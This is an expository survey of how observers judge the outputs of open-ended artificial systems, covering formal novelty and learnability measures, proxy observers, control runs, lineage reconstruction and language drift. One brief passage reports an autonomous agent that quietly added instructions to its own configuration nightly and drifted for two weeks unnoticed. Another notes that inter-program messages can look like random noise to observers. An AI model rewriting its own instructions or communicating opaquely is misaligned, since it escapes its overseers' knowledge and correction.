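# Interpreting the outputs of open-ended artificial systems

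## What open-ended systems produce and what an observer has to decide

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Biological evolution is the standard natural example, and human science and technology are others. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulations of evolving populations, have long wanted software with the same property, but their simulations often stopped producing novelty after a while. Open-endedness has become a more practical concern now that language models write programs, propose proofs and pass messages to one another in long automated runs. Some of their output is very different from anything in the starting material, and an observer has to decide whether a strange design or message has any structure, what it is about, and whether to believe it.

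*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness in a way that later papers have adopted and extended. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be images, programs, game strategies, messages, proofs or any other product. An observer, which can be a person, a group or another model, tries to predict what comes next in the sequence. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that if the observer's knowledge stopped growing today, there would always be some later artifact harder to predict than the ones before it. Learnability means that seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict. The paper writes both conditions as inequalities on the observer's prediction error and credits the artificial-life researcher Lisa Soros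 with the informal version, that we will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

Their everyday example is a research student who follows a rival laboratory's papers. The student keeps finding results that the earlier papers did not prepare them for, yet reading those papers still helps them understand the latest one. The student also ignores the font and attends to the method, which illustrates that the observer decides which features of an artifact count.

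Open-ended artificial systems can produce strategies, environments and texts. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, developed a series of strategies during training. Experts could study these and improve, but later strategies still beat them. In POET (2019), simulated environments evolve alongside the agents that must master them, and small mutations keep producing challenges that nobody specified. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents live, reproduce and die in a grid world and leave behind texts that later agents can read and build on.

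### The answer depends on who is looking

Hughes and colleagues imagine three observers of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs unpredictable but cannot grasp the principles behind them, so the designs are novel to it but not learnable. A student of aerospace engineering is also surprised by the designs, but can study the earlier ones and be better prepared for the next. A superintelligent alien with a vast knowledge of flight understands every design and finds none of them new. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student, even though all three observers see the same designs.

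An observer who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing novel in any policy of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo. An average club player would find the policies novel quite early in AlphaZero's training, but at some point would stop learning from them because the style had become too strange to borrow from.

Memory and time also limit open-endedness. A person who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order may find the series open-ended for years, until they start to forget what they have read. Someone who no longer remembers what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, however many articles came before. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks drawn from about 25 billion variants, kept showing new abilities for roughly a month of training before the novelty began to flatten, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that horizon. *LLM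 Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that no system is absolutely open-ended, since the implementation is always bounded, and that the most anyone can ask is that the behavior appears unbounded from above.

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is more than a matter of taste because it can be measured once the observer is fixed. Researchers can show a chosen group of people a set amount of a system's history and test how well they predict what comes next. This is a fair argument, but the result still depends heavily on the choice of observer. Since people cannot look at everything, researchers often use a model as a proxy for a human judge. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a search for simulated worlds whose images keep changing in ways that a vision-language model registers as new, though a person might not agree. The model's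 judgments also steer the search, so the worlds that survive are those it scores highly. *TerraLingua* avoids this steering by keeping its proxy, called an AI Anthropologist, outside the simulation, where it reads logs and artifacts without influencing the agents.

The definition of open-endedness is also unsettled. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) builds on Hughes and colleagues but focuses on an agent that has to act rather than on an observer. Under its definition, an environment is open-ended if the agent can keep doing better only by acquiring information at a rate that does not fade to zero. Unlimited rewards or an infinite choice of actions are not enough. For interpreting outputs from outside, the observer-based definition is more useful because it is defined by what the observer can predict and learn.

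### The fixed-dataset argument, and what has changed

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues also argued that the foundation models of the day, large models trained on fixed collections of text and images, were not open-ended. If a model could learn the distribution of its data, then in principle an observer could too. Every further output would then be a draw from a distribution the observer already knew. Individual outputs might still be unpredictable, as dice rolls are, but the observer would learn nothing more from them.

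Strictly, this holds for an observer who can model the whole training set, which no person can. Hughes and colleagues conceded that a model may look open-ended to people across broad subjects because human memory is limited. They also noted that developers retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own use, and that a model might recombine ideas without limit if given fresh context and an external measure of validity.

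Much of the later work has supplied that context and external measure. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of candidate programs. In the loop described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the high scorers become the parents of the next round. The model's weights need not change. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solutions on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set a new record on about 20%. Hughes and colleagues already knew of FunSearch, an earlier program of this type, and regarded it as confined to specific domains.

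Other systems do change as they work. The method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) continues to train a language model while the model works on a single problem, using the model's own attempts as training data. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compares that approach with leaving the weights alone and updating an external memory of lessons from earlier attempts. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, places current systems on a continuum from static models to agents with memory, tools and the ability to rewrite their own instructions.

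These search programs are still not fully open-ended. *AgentDiscover* (2026) points out that people write the search procedure in advance for nearly all such systems, and people usually supply the problem and the scoring rule too. A search for a better solution to one problem ends, at the latest, when it reaches the best possible solution. So the 2024 argument still has force against a model sampled on its own, but it applies to fewer of the systems whose outputs people now need to interpret.

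In the newer systems, each artifact also has a history for the observer to consider. Its lineage is the chain of earlier artifacts from which the system made it. Outputs can drift along that chain, accumulating differences from the starting material or from ordinary human usage. In POET each mutation is small, so an environment's ancestors are a good guide to its present features. In other systems, the record may be poor or nobody may be reading it. Sheth and colleagues relay a report that an agent running on OpenClaw, software for autonomous assistants, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's own configuration file. Two weeks passed before anyone noticed that its behavior had drifted.

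### When people can no longer learn

Under the definition, a system stops being open-ended for people if its artifacts become too complex for them to learn from, even if it goes on producing structure that a better-equipped observer could follow. This can happen without any change inside the system.

Go has not reached that point for strong players, though the gap between them and the best programs is wide. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of relative playing strength, while AlphaGo Zero, another successor of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Even so, games between humans from 2018 to 2021 contain more inventive openings and better moves than earlier games. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when researchers replayed 300 years of human games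 through a similar program, its choices agreed with the humans' increasingly often over that period, with a steep rise after 2017. Some of that agreement could come from players memorizing openings without being able to say what is good about them, and an observer cannot distinguish this from understanding by comparing moves alone.

Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct or that it works, while understanding it means being able to explain why it holds and to use the reason in new cases. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) concerns the problem of fitting as many ones as possible into a matrix of zeros and ones without creating a forbidden submatrix. A program can check that a proposed matrix obeys this rule, but an observer can't learn from the check why so many ones fit or how to do the same for a larger matrix. An observer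 who can no longer learn from a system may therefore still be able to verify what it produces, at least in fields where a check of this kind exists.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar output

People call machine outputs "alien" for several largely unrelated reasons. Sometimes they only mean that the machine is very capable or that its goals differ from ours, and we can describe both in ordinary terms. Outputs are harder to interpret when they involve an idea that people were unlikely to have, a code that only its users can read, or a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. All three may make no sense to an observer, who would need different evidence to identify each one.

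An unlikely idea is one that people probably wouldn't think of but can grasp once somebody explains it. The famous example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol; the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) proposes that there are coherent research directions that no existing community of researchers is placed to think of, and these are unlikely ideas too. To recognize an unlikely idea, an observer can check whether people understand it after it is explained.

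Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran that test on a puzzle in which players choose a path through a network of gains and losses. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Of 600 people in all-human groups, one discovered it. A learning algorithm found it within five minutes. The researchers then put three machine players into only the first generation of 15 other groups and let each later generation learn from the one before. People in nine of those groups still used the strategy in the last generation. The researchers designed the puzzle so that the winning strategy would be hard to find and easy to pass on, so the result shows that such ideas can exist but doesn't show how common they are. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, the protein-structure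 program, which outperforms people but whose discoveries have not yet turned into new human intuitions.

A private code calls for different evidence, because no human can explain what it means. Animal communication is the closest well-studied parallel. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point to sperm whales, whose calls combine features such as rhythm and tempo in structured ways, though much of what the calls do remains unknown. Models can also pick out notes, syllables and phrases in canary song without human labels. Finding such units establishes structure but not meaning. To investigate meaning, an observer has to study which situations bring on a given signal and whether a receiver behaves differently when somebody alters it. The content may be ordinary; for example, two programs could use an unreadable string to agree on a price.

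Even a perfect account of the users' behavior might not produce a translation of a distinction for which humans have no concept. Such a distinction is usually a representation, an internal structure that tracks some regularity and that the system uses in its computation. Pierucci and colleagues hypothesize that language models may contain representations for which people have no adequate concept, but this is hard to confirm. Researchers may be able to identify such a structure by locating it, measuring it and altering it with predictable effects. Semantic interpretation, which means saying in human terms what the structure stands for, can still fail, either because no concept exists or because nobody has found the right one yet. A failed search for a label looks the same in both cases. An observer should therefore be slow to put an output in this category, and should first rule out that it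 is an unlikely idea badly explained or a private code nobody has deciphered.

### The decisions, in order

In *TerraLingua*, an agent named Being9, running on the language model GPT-5.1, wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." This is about as readable as an artifact gets, but an outside observer still has seven things to decide about it. It makes sense to decide them in order, since an early mistake can waste all the later work, but later decisions don't always depend on earlier ones. For example, a mathematician can check a matrix without knowing what produced it.

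1. Is there structure? For an English sentence the answer is plainly yes. For a string of unknown symbols it takes statistics, and an observer of a long series also has to ask whether the later items add anything to the earlier ones.
2. Where did it come from? Being9 may have adapted a text that another agent left behind, or the line may owe more to the human aphorisms in the model's training data. The lineage is the place to look.
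3. What does it refer to? "Grid" presumably means the simulated world. Whatever connects a symbol to the thing it is about is its grounding, and familiar words do not guarantee that the connection is the familiar one.
4. What produced it? Some set of representations inside the model led to these words, and the words alone do not reveal which.
5. Can people learn it? Here there is hardly anything to learn. A Go strategy or a new proof technique is another matter.
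6. Is it correct? Artifacts in *TerraLingua* do outlast the agents that make them, so the second half of the sentence is true in at least that sense. The first half would need checking against the rules of the simulation.
7. Can anyone rely on it? An engineer who wanted to store something important in such artifacts would need to know under what conditions they disappear, and a true sentence about how they usually behave does not settle that.

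## Telling structured novelty from noise and repetition

Finding structure in ten thousand images or programs from a long run is harder than finding it in a single English sentence, because a system can keep changing without producing anything an observer could learn, or produce ever larger artifacts that add little to the first ones. Researchers haven't agreed on how to tell these cases apart. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a paper on simulated lifeforms, notes that the field still needs robust metrics.

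Hughes and colleagues' definition suggests a procedure. The researcher chooses an observer, decides which features of the artifacts count, and decides how to score a wrong prediction. The researcher then records the artifacts in the order the system made them, tests the record for novelty and then for learnability, and compares it with a similar control run that lacks the suspected source of structure.

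### Choices that come before any measurement

An observer's early choices can determine the result. *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* (Misra, 2009) gives the example of a toy chemistry made of binary strings, which at one moment contains 00101 twice and 10101, 010, 0100 and 10100 once each. An observer who treats every string as an individual would correctly count six entities, while one who groups the strings by their first three digits would also be correct in counting three.

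The observer also needs a distance measure, such as the number of digits in which two strings differ, and a limit on how far an entity can change and still count as the same entity. Under a stricter limit, more mutated entities count as new, so an observer who hopes to find novelty can get more of it from the same run by tightening the limit.

Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the scoring rule in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent a more interesting series, and credit the system with it. In practice, this means writing down the features and the scoring rule before anyone looks at the run.

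### The two inequalities

Let l(t, T) be the observer's loss on artifact T after seeing the history up to artifact t. Bits are a convenient unit for this loss. A prediction that gives 256 values equal probability has a loss of 8 bits, and a prediction that is certain and correct has a loss of 0. E[l(t, T)] is the average loss over the system's randomness. An experimenter would estimate this average by running several identical copies of the system.

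- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[l(t, T′)] > E[l(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[l(t′, T)] < E[l(t, T)].

In the tables below, each row is a point at which the observer stopped learning, and each column is a later artifact. A system is novel if the numbers in every row keep reaching new highs from left to right. It is learnable if the numbers in every column fall from top to bottom.

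Suppose first that l = T − t. Each artifact might contain everything in the previous one plus one new element, which adds one bit to the loss if the observer hasn't seen it. The loss is then the number of elements the observer has yet to see, and the system is both novel and learnable.

| History seen | Artifact 4 | Artifact 5 | Artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
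| t = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The second table describes a noisy television, which shows only uniform random static. An observer who starts with the wrong expectations can improve its predictions for a while, and Hughes and colleagues call the static learnable during that phase. Once the observer has learned that all 256 brightness levels are equally likely, every pixel takes 8 bits to encode from then on.

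| History seen | Artifact 4 | Artifact 5 | Artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| t = 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| t = 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

No later frame is harder than an earlier one, so the static isn't novel. It also fails the strict learnability condition by this point, because the loss has stopped falling. A system that keeps showing the same picture produces an equally flat table, with zeros in place of the eights. Noise and repetition therefore fail in the same way, and an observer has to look at the size of the loss as well as its trend to tell them apart.

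In the third table, l = T however much history the observer has seen. This happens if artifact T is a string of T fresh coin tosses. Longer strings are harder to predict, but seeing earlier tosses doesn't help the observer predict new ones.

| History seen | Artifact 4 | Artifact 5 | Artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| t = 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| t = 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

This system is novel but not learnable. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar case in which someone keeps switching the noisy television to a new, arbitrary distribution. Each channel may surprise the observer, but the previous channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

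The inequalities rule out both kinds of television, but they let through some systems that most people would want to exclude. One example is a program that keeps a running list of coin tosses, where artifact T is the first T tosses. An observer who has seen the first t tosses still has to guess the other T − t. This produces exactly the first table, so the program is open-ended under the formal definition, even though all an observer can learn from it is that earlier tosses stay in place. Hughes and colleagues suggest, for a different practical reason, subtracting an estimate of irreducible randomness from the loss. Here that would reduce every entry in the table to zero, but an observer of an unfamiliar system doesn't know which part of the error is irreducible, and finding out is much of the original problem.

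Hughes and colleagues also state the definition in terms of compression. The observer uses what it has learned so far to encode each artifact as briefly as possible, and the length of the code replaces the prediction error. The definition requires that later artifacts need longer codes when the observer's history is fixed, and that a longer history shortens the code for any given artifact. The encoding may lose detail up to a fixed tolerance, which lets the observer ignore details such as fonts. Hughes and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

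### What a finite record can show

The novelty condition is a claim about what always happens, so no finite record can prove it. If a run stops at artifact 1,000, nobody knows whether a harder artifact would have come later. A finite record can't refute the condition either, since a long stretch without a harder artifact might end at artifact 1,001. Learnability is easier to refute, because one well-measured case in which extra history failed to lower the average loss is enough. But no number of successes would prove that it holds for the artifacts still to come.

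Hughes and colleagues deal with this by letting an observer call a system open-ended up to a stated time horizon, as they do for the month or so of AdA's training. Taken literally, the definition still fails if the later, harder artifact must also fall inside the window, because nothing harder can follow the hardest artifact there. In practice, a researcher can report a rising trend over a stated period.

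A strict reading of learnability is also too harsh, because one confusing artifact could disqualify a system. Hughes and colleagues offer a looser version, which requires only that the probability of extra history failing to reduce the loss stay below a small number δ. If δ is 0.05, a student still counts as learning when one new paper in fifty doesn't help.

Forgetting is a harder problem with human observers. Suppose a reader's loss on a certain article is 5 bits after reading 10 others and 3 bits after reading 50. After 200, it rises to 4 bits because the reader has begun to forget. Then l(200, T) > l(50, T), and learnability fails even though the articles have not changed. An experimenter can let readers keep notes, but the result then applies to readers with notes, who may be much better observers than readers without them.

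A system can also pass both tests, producing artifacts that stay novel and learnable for years, and still miss something easy in its field. Hughes and colleagues mention simple Go strategies that amateurs can learn and that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero.

### Models as proxy observers

ASAL, the 2024 search method in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, uses CLIP as a proxy for a human observer. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet, turns each picture into a list of numbers so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. For every frame of a simulation, ASAL finds the most similar earlier frame and records the similarity between the two. The simulation's score is the average of these similarities, and a lower score means more novelty.

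If the maxima for three frames are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.70, and the simulation is moving away from everything it has shown before. If they are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, the mean is about 0.99, and each frame is nearly a copy of an earlier one. ASAL can detect repeating cycles because it compares each frame with all the earlier frames instead of only the last one. A simulation that cycles through the same ten pictures changes at every step, but after the first cycle each picture has a near-perfect match in the past.

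The researchers scored all 262,144 rule sets in a family of simulations where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. Conway's Game of Life, the most famous member of the family, ranked in the top 5%. People have found the Game of Life interesting for decades, so its high rank is mildly reassuring, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 rule sets. The researchers did not run the same search on two other kinds of simulation because early experiments suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there.

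ASAL's score covers only the novelty half of the definition. A simulation that jumped between unrelated pictures would score well, as would the television with the switched channels, because the score doesn't reward a history that helps with prediction. Using CLIP probably filters out some noise. Any two frames of static differ in almost every pixel, but a model trained on ordinary pictures is likely to represent them similarly. The paper also reports that a simulation found by comparing raw pixels settled down when plotted in CLIP's representation, while one found with CLIP kept moving, even further than the Game of Life. But the researchers used CLIP both to select that simulation and to measure it, so this result would be likely whether or not CLIP's measurements matched human judgment.

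A series that is novel for CLIP may not be novel for a person. The researchers argue that it should be, because CLIP's representations are related to human ones. In an experiment on a related task, finding a varied set of simulations, they replaced CLIP with an image-only model called DINOv2 and then with raw pixels. They judged the galleries from CLIP slightly better than those from DINOv2, and both clearly better than those from pixels. This is their own impression of some pictures, which is weaker evidence than a test on people who don't know which method produced which gallery. Such a test could ask people to rank runs by how surprising they were and to guess upcoming frames, and then compare the answers with the scores. Hughes and colleagues list direct human feedback as one way to assess open-endedness, alongside language models as judges and statistical predictors. Until someone makes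 the comparison for a given proxy, its score shows only that a series is novel for that proxy. This also applies when the proxy is a language model that reads text logs, as in *TerraLingua*.

### A control with selection switched off

Artificial-life researchers in the 1990s were already worried about mistaking random change for progress. Mutation constantly produces new genotypes in a simulated population, and most are useless. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems and in the Biosphere*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) measured how long new genotypes last. They gave each genotype a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists. If three genotypes are alive with ages 10, 4 and 1, the diversity is 3, the cumulative activity is 15 and the mean activity is 5. A high mutation rate raises diversity but keeps activity low, because few new genotypes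 survive for long.

A useless genotype can still survive by luck, so the researchers also needed to know how much activity luck alone would produce. To estimate this, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used a "neutral shadow" of Echo, John Holland's model of agents that gather resources, fight, trade and mate. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, a random member of the shadow population reproduces, and whenever an agent dies, a random member of the shadow dies. The mutation rate is also the same, so the two populations differ only in that a genotype's usefulness has no effect on its survival in the shadow.

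The researchers then looked for the age at which a count was as likely to come from Echo as from the shadow, and treated survival past roughly that age as evidence of adaptation. The age was about 210,000 time steps in one run and about 6,600 in another with different settings, so a genotype's raw age means little without a control.

When mutation was close to its maximum, nearly every agent in Echo had a unique genotype and diversity stayed very high, but no activity remained after the researchers subtracted the shadow's. They put such runs in class 1, which has no adaptive activity. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interactions and a fairly high cost of living, Echo showed more activity than its shadow, but its diversity stayed bounded, so they put it in class 2. They put the fossil record, represented by two datasets, one covering 7,111 families of organisms, in class 3, where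 adaptive activity grows without bound.

The comparison between Echo and its shadow is convincing because the two match so closely, but the comparison with the fossil record is less convincing because fossils have no shadow. Bedau and colleagues treated a family's presence in the record alone as good evidence of adaptation, and they acknowledged that diversity can appear to grow because younger rocks offer more fossils to study. They suspected in 1998 that no artificial system had reached class 3, but they were judging the simulations of that time.

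Researchers could build the same kind of control for a program search like AlphaEvolve by choosing each round's parents at random instead of by score. The shadow run would still contain plenty of structure, since a language model writes sensible code even when nothing selects for it. The control would therefore isolate what selection contributes, but it wouldn't measure how much of the structure came from the model's training.

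Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, used controls at a finer scale, disabling the instructions in a digital organism's genome one at a time and competing each altered strain against the original. Because even identical strains finish unevenly by chance, they first ran 20 contests of the original against itself. They accepted a difference only if it fell outside the central 98% of the spread estimated from those contests. They also reduced their count of important instructions to allow for the 1% of false alarms they expected.

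In their work, a short side-by-side run suggested that certain stripped-down genomes behaved just like the originals, but 21 of them were significantly less fit in longer contests. A brief test that shows no difference may therefore have been too short to detect one.

Moreno and colleagues found ten distinct body forms in the population they studied. Novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related in it, and sometimes moved in different directions. They had picked this population out of 40 for its unusual shape, so it may not be typical, but it does show that a rise in novelty doesn't necessarily mean a rise in complexity or adaptation.

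### When the observer has to revise the model

All of these measures count something the observer chose beforehand. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) classify novelty as variation, innovation or emergence, depending on how much of the observer's description has to change.

In variation, a variable that the observer already tracks takes a new value, so the observer's model needs no revision. Innovation forces the observer to change the model, for instance by adding a new type of thing or relationship. Emergence forces the observer to change the meta-model, the stock of concepts from which the observer builds models. For example, an observer whose meta-model contains only individuals would have to add the idea of a level to describe individuals that join into a larger whole.

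In *Open-Endedness*, a short companion paper, Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues apply the distinction between variation, innovation and emergence to the Game of Life. The program contains only cells and a rule about neighbors, and a new arrangement of live cells is variation. People who watch the program soon start to talk about gliders, patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders are a case of emergence because they belong to a higher level that does not appear in the code. Once an observer has the idea of a traveling pattern, a new kind of traveling pattern would only be an innovation.

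Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can keep producing innovation or emergence. They doubt that ordinary simulations can, because the running code cannot use a pattern such as a glider as a building block, even when observers can see it. One remedy they discuss is a simulator that detects a new pattern on its own and writes new code to capture it, which they left as an open research question in 2016. Their doubt applies less clearly to current systems that rewrite their own programs.

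Their classification also creates a problem for measurement. Susan Stepney, who co-wrote it, and Hickinbotham later argued that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, because a truly open-ended system will eventually move outside the current model of its behavior, and therefore outside any measure based on that model. They suggest that researchers study the mechanisms that produce open-endedness instead.

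Hughes and colleagues disagree. They argue that open-endedness becomes measurable once the observer is fixed, and they suggest that reasonable observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. Observers should agree if being reasonable means that their predictions eventually come close to those of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and Hughes and colleagues treat the agreement of all reasonable observers as an open question.

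Fixing the observer answers the charge of subjectivity well but only partly answers Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument, because an open-ended system might outgrow the scoring rule that the observer fixes in advance. An observer could avoid this by predicting raw pixels or bytes, since any future image or text will still consist of them, but then a change of font counts as much as a change of idea. Bedau and colleagues, whose counters could be outgrown in the same way, thought the problem might be less serious in practice because a big change at one level often leaves traces at others. For example, statistics on cell types would have registered the origin of multicellular life. An observer can therefore track several levels at once and treat a sudden, unexplained shift in one of them as a reason to revise the model.

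### False patterns and hidden ones

Observers also find structure that isn't there. Twenty tosses of a fair coin contain a run of at least four identical results about 77% of the time, and many people who saw such a run would suspect the coin. An observer who checks a random series for 100 different features, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect about five of them to look meaningful. Plotting methods can also add structure. The ASAL paper reports that UMAP, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, often did this to the paths of its simulations, so the paper plots them another way. A simple safeguard is to mix the real series with shuffled copies and see whether observers can pick it out.

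A program's size can also be a misleading guide to its complexity. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish studied Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, using a measure of complexity that depends on how many different strings mean the same thing to whoever interprets them. Tierra has 32 instructions, so each takes 5 bits and a program of 80 instructions takes 400. If 20 of those instructions could be anything without affecting what the program does, there are 32²⁰ equivalent programs, which accounts for 100 bits and leaves a complexity of 300 bits.

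In the run Standish measured, program length rose from 80 instructions to 526 with no sign of an increase in complexity. One 397-instruction program had a complexity equivalent to about 34 instructions, compared with about 70 for an 80-instruction program from the start of the run. Most of the extra length was padding. Standish cautions, however, that the run was not especially long and that complexity may take longer to build up.

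Standish's measure also sensibly gives random strings a complexity of zero, because a human reader would class them all as gibberish, and almost every string belongs to that class. The usual definition of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a string, gives random strings the highest possible score.

But a string that looks like gibberish to one interpreter may be a message to another. A good compression program removes the regularities it can find in a text, so what remains looks close to random. A good cipher deliberately makes text look random, so that no practical test can distinguish its output from noise without the key. An observer without the key would fill in the table of eights and put the string in the gibberish class, while the intended recipient could read it. Two programs that keep shortening their messages to save time could also end up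 with a code that looks just as random, even if neither is trying to keep anything secret. Statistics on the strings alone can't show whether they are noise or messages, so a report of "no structure found" should always list the methods the observer tried.

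## Tracing drift and decoding unfamiliar languages

An observer often has more evidence than the output string itself. If a system keeps its intermediate artifacts, the observer can trace the changes from material that people understand to the output they don't. If those artifacts are gone, or the agents never started from a human language, the observer has to work more like a codebreaker or a field biologist, and is much more likely to settle on a convincing but wrong interpretation.

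### Reading a lineage

To rebuild a lineage, an observer needs to know when the system made each artifact and which earlier artifacts went into it. The observer works back from the strange artifact to the nearest ancestor that makes sense, then reads forward, noting what changed at each step and what the change did. A 200-line program may be too hard to understand on its own, but if it is the fortieth version and each version changed about five lines, the observer can study about forty small changes instead, often with a score before and after each one. Some changes will have done nothing and survived by luck, so it helps to undo a change and rerun the program before concluding that the change served a purpose.

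In POET, the environments are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground that a simulated two-legged walker has to cross. The program keeps a mutated course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Since the mutations are small, even a bizarre course closely resembles the one it was mutated from, and somebody who has watched a walker cross narrow gaps will understand what it must do to cross a wider one.

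The walkers have a separate ancestry, though. POET regularly tries walkers from one course on another and replaces the current walker if the transferred one does better. One walker that had learned to shuffle along flat ground on a bent knee moved to a course with stumps, learned to stand up there, and later returned to the flat ground. An observer who read only the flat course's history would see a sudden improvement but not its cause.

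POET's code makes the copies, so it can record parentage exactly. Ancestry is harder to establish when agents read several texts and write a new one in their own words.

### Inferred ancestry in a simulated society

*TerraLingua* is a good test of lineage reading because its agents do that themselves. Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. An agent starts with 50 units of energy, loses one at every time step, regains some by eating, and lives for at most 100 steps. It sees only nearby cells and carries a short note to itself from one step to the next. It can also give or steal energy and broadcast messages, and other agents can edit, take or destroy the texts it leaves behind. The weights of the agents' language model never change, so anything the population learns across generations has to pass through messages or texts. The researchers ran eight versions of the world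 five times each, for up to 3,000 steps.

The AI Anthropologist, a pair of Claude models, reconstructs the texts' ancestry afterward. For each new or modified text, a model receives the content, the author's reasoning, what the author could see and remember, and a list of possible ancestors. It picks the ancestors and gives each link a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers used only links of 0.7 or more to measure chain length.

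One reconstructed lineage begins with notes about first meetings and offers to collaborate. In later notes, these become project ideas, then a formal protocol for sharing energy, and eventually a master plan. Further texts add information from other agents' food maps. An observer who found only the master plan might credit it to a single gifted planner. In another lineage, an agent left markers to find its own way around the grid, and other agents later used them to find food.

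Reuse was mostly local. On average, about 41% of the agents in an artifact's community read it, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Some of that gap comes from the method, because artifact exchanges were one of the interactions the researchers used to define communities.

The longest chain of ancestors in a run averaged 175 artifacts in the standard version of the world and 51 in a blind version, where agents could write texts but never see any afterward. Some links in the blind version may be real, since agents remember what they have just written and hear their neighbors' messages. Others may be cases where two agents wrote similar notes independently and the model labeled one as the ancestor of the other. The blind version therefore works a little like the neutral shadow that Bedau and colleagues built for Echo, because it gives a rough idea of how much ancestry the method finds without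 any direct reading. Chains were more than three times as long in the standard version, even though the blind runs lasted longer and gave chains more time to grow. This is good evidence of reuse, but any single link could still be wrong.

The Anthropologist also scored each new text for novelty from 0 to 5, comparing it with everything written earlier in the same run and averaging five attempts. Most texts scored zero. In the standard version, 0.21% scored above 4.2 and 0.19% scored between 3 and 4.2. The score depends heavily on timing. A note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 at the start of a run, when there was nothing to compare it with, while an offer to cooperate one step later scored 1.

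When food was plentiful, 1.06% of texts scored above 4.2, but the longest chains averaged only 102. The researchers conclude that these agents produced more noise and built less on one another's work. Run length may also matter, because the first greeting always counts as new and makes up a larger share of the notes in a short run. But run length can't be the whole explanation, because the runs in which a prompt urged agents to be creative were even shorter, and only 0.19% of their texts scored that high.

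The many zeros suggest that most steps in a lineage are minor variations, so an observer tracing it can concentrate on the few that aren't.

The Anthropologist also reads the agents' life histories. It first labels events and behaviors, such as altruism or deception, and must support each label with an exact quotation from the log. In a second pass, it checks the labels against the log and corrects or discards the bad ones. The researchers acknowledge that it can still misclassify events but report no error rate. They also mention comparing its analyses with human assessments but give no results.

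### How task rewards change a language

*TerraLingua*'s agents mostly wrote ordinary English, since the simulation didn't retrain them. A language is much more likely to drift when training rewards agents for completing a task together, regardless of how they talk.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which drift is easy to measure. One translation model turns a French sentence into English, and a second turns that English into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. The researchers then trained the pair on image captions, rewarding the first model only according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence. The reward did not depend on whether the intermediate message was still English.

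BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. The German BLEU score improved from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Given a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first model sent "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated the word "table" five more times. The second model still produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table.

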